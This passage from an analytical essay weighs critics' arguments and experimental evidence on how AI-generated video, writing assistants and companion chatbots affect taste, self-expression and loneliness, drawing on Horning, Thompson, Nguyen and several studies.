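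Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, has a better explanation for the poll result than the obvious one, that half the public dislikes Hilary Mantel's writing. In Read's account, most people want to prefer human writing, so they guess which passage is human and vote for it. They guess poorly because they associate smooth, clear prose with people and odd or difficult prose with machines. The poll would then measure how well people recognize a machine's style, although it asked what they liked.

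In *AI and beauty*, the English teacher Wageman admits to liking the plain style of a quiz passage paired with one by McCarthy, but choosing McCarthy's after suspecting that the other was AI. Wageman spent the rest of the quiz trying to spot the AI and soon stopped caring about any of the passages. Wageman concludes that what a person prefers in isolation can be quite different from what they want from reading, which in this case is contact with another mind. Experiments support the idea that authorship matters, but the effect is modest. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that telling people AI was involved lowered their ratings of a piece of writing by 6.2 percent on average.

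In *Why tech bros are obsessed with "taste"*, the New Yorker writer Kyle Chayka takes the poll as a possible sign that the internet has become so polluted that it has "warped our ability to exercise taste at all". This applies Horning's claim about deskilling to judgment. But the poll can't show a decline without an earlier poll to compare it with, and the closest thing to one counts against the claim. As a commenter on Read's post points out, the critic I.A. Richards gave Cambridge undergraduates unsigned poems in the 1920s, long before the internet, and they preferred the mediocre ones and dismissed the difficult ones as incoherent.

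*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) provides more evidence on whether training in writing affects readers' taste. Writers from graduate creative-writing programmes and three AI models imitated fifty award-winning authors, and 28 readers with the same training as the writers and 516 general readers compared the results blind. According to Wageman's summary, the trained readers preferred the human imitations at first, but switched to the AI versions once the researchers had fine-tuned a model on the authors' own books. The trained readers did notice something lacking in the first AI versions, but a better model satisfied them. Wageman fairly objects that imitating someone else is an unnatural way for a person to write, but this doesn't explain why the trained readers changed their preference.

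### Ben Thompson's case for Sora

These tests all treat people as an audience. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks the most important effect of generated video is on people who had never made anything. His article *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* divides the life of an idea into creation, substantiation (turning it into a finished thing), duplication, distribution and consumption. Printing made duplication cheap, and the internet did the same for distribution. Some people still had ideas they couldn't carry out, and Thompson argues that OpenAI's app Sora solved that problem for video.

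An old rule of thumb says 90 percent of internet users consume, 9 percent edit or pass things on, and 1 percent create. Thompson now wonders how much of that split came from human nature and how much from the difficulty of making things. People who loved Sora told him they lost hours to making clips, many of them starring friends whose likenesses the app could insert. This is a good answer to part of Horning's case, because a silly video of a friend goes to someone who can laugh at it or object, while Ana's playlist hid the other people involved.

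An idea may not be so easy to separate from its execution. Painters often discover what a picture is about by getting it wrong, and a tool that finishes the picture in seconds skips that stage. But a person who generates twenty clips and throws away nineteen is certainly judging them. Whether Sora trained people's taste or replaced it probably depended on whether they kept the first result.

Thompson himself at first preferred Vibes, Meta's feed of only AI video, and found its fantastical landscapes calming. When he is tired, he writes, "I want to passively consume." In the evenings he is close to the ideal user, but he also publishes several articles and podcasts a week, so he seems to have kept his judgment.

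Sora reached 100,000 downloads on its first day and soon passed a million, but by January 2026 it had fallen out of the top 100 iPhone apps in the United States, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026). On 24 March, six months after the launch, OpenAI said it would drop Sora and wind down a partnership under which Disney was to license its characters, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the date developers' access would end. Meanwhile, Meta was expanding Vibes, and in February 2026 it was testing a separate app in Brazil and Mexico, Social Media Today reported. Meta said early interest was strong, though eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI's Sora* notes that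 it gave no exact usage figures.

The evidence is too thin to conclude that people tire of making videos but never of watching them. A download chart counts new users, so an app can drop out of it while its existing users stay. In a statement to Engadget, reported in *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), OpenAI attributed the closure partly to growing demand for computing power and said that the research team would work on simulations for robotics. That fits Horning's view of slop as advertising, since a company would drop an advertisement once it had a better use for the money, but it would also drop an ordinary product that was losing popularity.

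### Whose taste becomes more valuable

Many people in the technology industry think that AI makes taste more important. In *Why We Like Things*, Nguyen quotes Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator: "When anyone can make anything, the big differentiator is what you choose to make." OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls taste "a new core skill". The reasoning follows the ordinary economic idea that when production becomes cheap, knowing what to produce becomes the scarce skill.

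Chayka calls this talk "taste-washing", an attempt to make unpopular tools look humane. That may be true of some people who talk this way, but Graham could have bad motives and still be right. The philosopher Robin James objects to the idea itself in It's Her Factory's *Aesthetic Taste in the AI era*. Immanuel Kant held that calling something beautiful means claiming that everyone else ought to agree. James stresses that this "everyone" left out most of humanity, but the person judging was at least accountable to other people. Nitin Nohria, a former dean of Harvard Business School, describes taste as a "human fingerprint" on decisions and a competitive advantage for leaders. James's point is that employees have to carry out a leader's decision whether or not they agree with the leader's taste.

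Nguyen reports a more practical doubt from the literary scholar Leif Weatherby. Language models have been trained on a great deal of criticism and many human ratings of their answers, so they already contain judgments of taste. Executives who call taste the last thing reserved for humans may just be worried about their own jobs.

Nguyen thinks taste is real but that the executives are wrong to describe it as a private gift. In 1835 the British politician William Ewart, worried that French goods looked better, called on Parliament to find ways of spreading good taste, and publicly funded design schools followed. A century later the artist Josef Albers had students at Black Mountain College in North Carolina criticize one another's work before the teacher did. Nguyen picked up a taste for cardamom pastries from a girlfriend who grew up speaking Swedish at home. Nguyen also follows Hannah Arendt's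 reading of Kant, in which people can't compel others to agree with their judgments of taste and have to "woo" their agreement. This is close to Horning's position, although Nguyen is much more cheerful about it.

Graham and Horning contradict each other less than they seem to, because Graham is talking about the people who decide what to make and Horning about the people who receive it. A record company could hire one person with very good judgment to pick ten songs out of ten thousand generated ones, and a million listeners could then play whatever the company released. Taste would become more valuable to the company even though fewer of its customers had it.

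Makers start out as audiences. Nguyen spent much of adolescence looking at posters for Swiss exhibitions and scans of Japanese fashion magazines, and learned to tell conventional designs from odd ones. Colleagues' criticism completed this training, and years later Nguyen could name the right typeface for a long article. A teenager with a feed of generated posters would also learn to tell them apart, but other people's clicks would already have selected those posters, and fewer of them would be odd.

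## How chatbots and writing tools take over self-expression

Suppose Ana sends one of the guitarist's tracks to her brother. He answers with a long email, mostly about a bad month at work. Her email program summarizes it in two lines and suggests three replies, and she taps the one that begins "So sorry to hear that". She might well have typed those words herself. In *Reciprocal human investment*, Horning tries to explain what is lost if the words are the same.

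### Why writing starts to look like a chore

In 2018 Google boasted that Smart Compose, which completes people's sentences in Gmail, was saving them from typing over a billion characters a week, enough to fill a thousand copies of *The Lord of the Rings*. Horning, writing in the Australian magazine Overland, finds this statistic bizarre because Google was treating imaginative writing as a kind of typing and assuming that people can put the effort they save on one document straight into a more rewarding one.

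The boast makes sense only if writing to someone is a burden, and Horning's argument starts there. He thinks the tools encourage people to see communication as "abstract labor", a Marxist term for work considered apart from who does it. If Ana's reply is that kind of work, anyone or anything could write it, and the only way to improve it is to finish it faster.

Horning rejects companies' claim that automating dull messages will leave people more time for conversations they care about. He argues that automation makes the remaining tasks more rote and draining, and that people end up doing more of them. He cites the journalist Josh Dzieza's report on pieceworkers who train AI models by clicking yes or no on scraps of text without context.

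People who write less get worse at it and eventually stop wanting to write at all. Besides lack of practice, Horning blames the amount of text that now exists to manipulate its readers. It makes starting to write seem harder, because people can't expect to be read in good faith. He expects the damage to reach even people's conversations with themselves.

Horning finally argues that a real exchange depends on "reciprocal human investment". Ana's sentence would have meant something because she had spent a few minutes thinking about her brother's month, and because he could assume that she had. Neither of them can supply this investment alone. Horning is therefore dismissive of answering AI text with extra sincerity. A person who performs sincerity without regard to anyone's response also communicates one-sidedly, and Horning thinks the fantasy of a purer communication we have lost is partly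 a product of the generated text.

*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), by Jess Hohenstein and colleagues, reports an experiment in which pairs of people chatted by text, some of them with suggested replies. The suggestions made the conversations quicker and more positive, and partners felt closer to people who used them. But people thought less of a partner they suspected of using them. Ana's brother would probably be pleased with her message until he suspected that she hadn't written it herself. The experiment supports Horning's view that people care about the effort behind words, though it also shows that a suggested reply can do some good when nobody notices it.

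### Horning's reply to Lincoln Michel

Horning was responding to the writer Lincoln Michel, whose article in The New Republic described a Google demonstration in which AI summarized unread emails and then wrote the replies. Michel imagined inboxes full of messages that nobody had read or written, followed by AI reviews of AI novels that nobody buys.

Horning is at first indifferent, since nobody will make him read the reviews. He jokes that machines interacting with one another might leave him feeling "comfortably somewhere" by contrast. People were avoiding each other's messages long before this, and critics have predicted since the first autocomplete tools that everyone's assistants would end up writing to each other. Horning also suggests that AI text could give ordinary advertising a nostalgic, handmade charm.

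If platforms were already as empty as Horning says, AI has less left to ruin, which weakens part of his case. He answers that Michel's vision extends an attitude from the office to all of culture, so that reading a novel or answering a friend feels like what the anthropologist David Graeber called a bullshit job, work that seems pointless even to the person doing it. He also expects AI-generated text to be hard to escape, with chatbots "continually haranguing us from all corners".

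That forecast has held up well. In May 2026 the programmer and blogger Simon Willison recommended an angry article by the journalist Jason Koebler on how hard AI writing has become to avoid. According to Willison (2026), Koebler finds filtering it out mentally exhausting and thinks it is starting to distort how people write without AI. Koebler calls the result the "Zombie Internet", in which people who use AI talk to people who don't, among various bots and agents. This mixture is harder for Horning to ignore than machines that write only to each other, because he has to work out whether a person wrote each message.

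His claim about rote work is weaker. Jacobin's *The Robots Are Coming for Our Souls* (2024) points out that someone whose job consists of lists, reports and form letters might use a language model to work less and enjoy life more. Horning would presumably reply that the employer will fill the saved hour with more form letters. That happens in many workplaces, but it depends on who controls the worker's time. It also isn't obvious what skill people build by writing form letters. Deskilling seems a greater danger with Ana's reply, because finding the words helped her work out what she thought about her brother's trouble.

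### Company without the risk

In 2024 Horning wrote that the trouble with chatbots would be that nobody could get them to shut up. He did not expect people to "depend too much on chatbots" or to find them adequately informative or emotionally satisfying.

*And you twist the darkness in your fingers*, which Reletter lists about two months before the post on the Deezer survey, raises the possibility that chatbots turn "seeking information" into an "alibi" for simulated company that carries no risk. For example, someone might ask at midnight how long cooked rice keeps and still be chatting at one. People presumably need the alibi because wanting company at that hour is harder to admit than wanting to know about rice. Horning's view here is close to Karlson-Carp's explanation of AI assistants, in which the user is escaping shame.

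Horning also mentions rereading Lukács's essay on reification at the start of *Petrified factuality*, a post from about a month earlier. In *The reified mind*, his essay on the same text, he grants that people can take "direct enjoyment" in talking to a language model, whether from mastery, control, flattery or simply entertainment. He predicts that apologists for chatbots will first sympathize with people who have relationships with chatbots, then call human relationships inefficient, then dangerously chaotic, and finally a menace to the established order.

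These texts revise the 2024 essay, which described chatbots as pursuing people. Horning now describes people seeking them out and enjoying the conversation. But his view on whether it satisfies anyone has changed less than it might appear, since he still calls it "ersatz". People often return to things that don't satisfy them, as he argued about social media in 2014.

The change was sensible, because the 2024 picture of an unwilling public no longer fits the evidence. jasmi.news' *AI friends too cheap to meter* cites a 2025 survey by the children's media charity Common Sense Media in which 52 percent of American teenagers regularly used AI companions. The survey excluded search and other uses of AI as a tool, such as using ChatGPT for homework.

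Evidence for the alibi itself is weaker. de Wynter, in *If Eleanor Rigby Had Met ChatGPT*, studied conversations with ChatGPT outside its advertised use as a task assistant. In those classified as lonely, 37 percent of users sought advice or validation. Some may have wanted company and needed an excuse, but lonely people also want advice on ordinary problems.

An experiment on loneliness supports Horning's remaining doubt better. Thomas reports in *Texting a random stranger better for loneliness than talking to a chatbot* that people who texted another college student every day for two weeks became about 9 percent less lonely. Messaging a chatbot on Discord, a chat platform, reduced loneliness by about 2 percent, the same as writing one sentence a day in a journal. Two weeks is short, and people who choose to use a chatbot may get more out of it than people who use one for an experiment.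 Still, if the chatbot had worked as company, it should have reduced loneliness more than the journal did.

### What people say to a chatbot

Livia Garofalo and Briana Vecchione, of the research institute Data & Society, study people who use language models for companionship or emotional support. They collect diaries, hold interviews and run focus groups, and many participants show them screenshots of their conversations. In *All the Lonely People* (2025), they don't say how many participants they had or how they found them, so their account is good evidence of why some people talk to chatbots but no evidence of how common each reason is.

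When the researchers asked participants when in the day they turned to a chatbot, they kept hearing "When I'm alone." Participants were relieved not to have to worry about being judged, being misunderstood or burdening anybody. One liked being able to talk "almost nonstop" and said it helped "to dissect and pick my own brain". Many began by saying they knew the chatbot wasn't real. Some would have preferred a friend or a therapist, but felt they had access to neither.

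The relief fits Horning's phrase about risk-free company. But these people still express themselves at length, and some say things they can't say anywhere else. They escape the social demand to be somebody, since there are no other people to impress. Garofalo and Vecchione compare the chatbot to a journal that talks back. A writing tool like Smart Compose supplies Ana's words to her brother, whereas a companion chatbot replaces him as the listener and leaves the words to her. Horning tends to treat these as the same problem, although someone could easily get plenty of practice at finding words and little at dealing with other people, or the reverse.

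A chatbot does remove a listener with a life of his own. Garofalo and Vecchione think it cannot surprise or challenge users beyond what the prompt allows, so talking to it may become an echo of users' own scripts. That is too strong, since chatbots sometimes disagree with people. But a user who dislikes the answer can ask for another or delete the conversation without hurting anyone's feelings. If Ana tells her brother he is wrong to quit his job, she still has to get along with him afterwards.

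The study also contains some evidence against deskilling. Participants had often never talked to anyone about their chatbot use before they spoke to the researchers, but in the focus groups they soon began asking each other questions and offering advice. This evidence is weak, because people who agree to join a focus group are probably more sociable than those who don't, but Horning offers no evidence for deskilling.

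MIT Media Lab researchers counted the benefits people mentioned in a Reddit forum for those with AI partners. According to FlowingData's *Analysis of AI companion usage* (2025), 12.2 percent cited less loneliness, 11.9 percent constant availability, 9.9 percent a safe space for expressing emotions and 5 percent the absence of judgment. People chose what to bring up in a sympathetic forum, so these figures don't measure how often each benefit occurs.

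### "Cruel companionship"

Horning says little about how companies make money from lonely people. Muldoon and Parke explain much of this in *Cruel companionship* (2025). They adapt "cruel optimism", the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's term for attachments to a promised good life that get in the way of people's actual wellbeing. In their account, a lonely person grows attached to a companion app that promises intimacy but can't return it. The company earns more from users who keep coming back, so it can profit from prolonging the loneliness it claims to cure. Muldoon and Parke call this the engagement-wellbeing paradox.

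They also explain why it may not help much that Garofalo and Vecchione's participants knew what they were talking to. The philosopher Tamar Gendler coined the word "alief" for an automatic response that conflicts with what a person believes, as when someone freezes on a glass floor they know is solid. A user can believe that the app feels nothing and still respond to its affection as if it were real.

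One study they cite describes men on Reddit who enjoyed training their Replika chatbots into ideal girlfriends, but also wanted a limited amount of spontaneity and sassiness. Even people who can order a compliant partner seem to miss being contradicted. This complicates the companies' promise of frictionless companionship and, to a lesser extent, Horning's argument, because it suggests that the wish for a real response persists despite heavy use.

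*Cruel companionship* is a work of theory and does not test its claims on users. It also deliberately leaves out general-purpose chatbots, because the firms behind them have different financial incentives, so its argument does not automatically apply to someone confiding in ChatGPT. Where it does apply, it is easier to defend than Horning's version. In a 2024 newsletter quoted in *The cultural politics of AI and the impasse of atomisation* (Carrigan, 2024), Horning describes the isolation of individuals as tech companies' "basic goal". Muldoon and Parke do not need to assume such a goal, because they base their argument on shrinking public services and the ordinary commercial pressures of a subscription business.

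### Experiments on writing with AI

Truthdig's *Large Language Muddle* recounts an MIT experiment that critics of chatbots often cite. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write short essays over three sessions, using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays, which tended to resemble one another.

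These writers seem to have experienced their own essays as what Horning describes as finished language with no speaker. But the experiment was small, and the participants were writing on set topics for no particular reader. Most students would say they might forget such an essay too. Forgetting a text is also different from losing the ability to write one. To show deskilling, researchers would need to follow people for months, then have them write without the tool and compare them with people who had never used it.

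The evidence on variety is firmer. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects from their own cultures, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions pushed the Indian participants towards American ways of writing, and saved the Americans more effort. In *The reified mind*, Horning complains that language models strip out what is individual in people's use of words. In this experiment, that loss fell unevenly, on the people whose writing was less like the model's.

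### People who struggle to say what they mean

Horning says AI will be very helpful to anyone who doesn't care about speaking in good faith. He overlooks people who care a great deal but can't find the words, and who might say nothing without a machine's help. A tenant who speaks little English may need to tell her landlord why the boiler is dangerous. A man with aphasia after a stroke may know exactly what he wants to tell his daughter but be unable to produce the words.

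The psychologist Paul Bloom makes the same kind of comparison about company in *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem* (Bloom, 2025). He accepts that some lonely people have no better option than a chatbot, but he worries about what the rest of us would become without the discomfort of loneliness. The tenant's case is stronger than the lonely person's, because she is using the machine to reach another human being.

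Horning's theory accommodates the tenant better than his tone suggests, because it never relied on a pure inner voice that a machine could corrupt. Suppose she describes the problem in her own language, rejects two drafts because they make her sound rude, and sends the third. She has thought about how the landlord will take it and is ready to answer his reply. By any reasonable reading, that is reciprocal investment, regardless of who chose the words. Ana invested less with her single tap, even though she writes well.

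Horning's claim that automation makes language tasks less meaningful is too general, because the effect depends on whether the tool replaces an effort the person could have made or makes one possible. He would be right to add that the tool also has drawbacks for the tenant. The Indian participants' experience suggests that a model may make her letter sound more like somebody else, and she may be less able than a fluent writer to notice. The landlord may also dismiss the letter as machine-made, although she meant every word, if he has learned to assume that nobody means what a polished message says.
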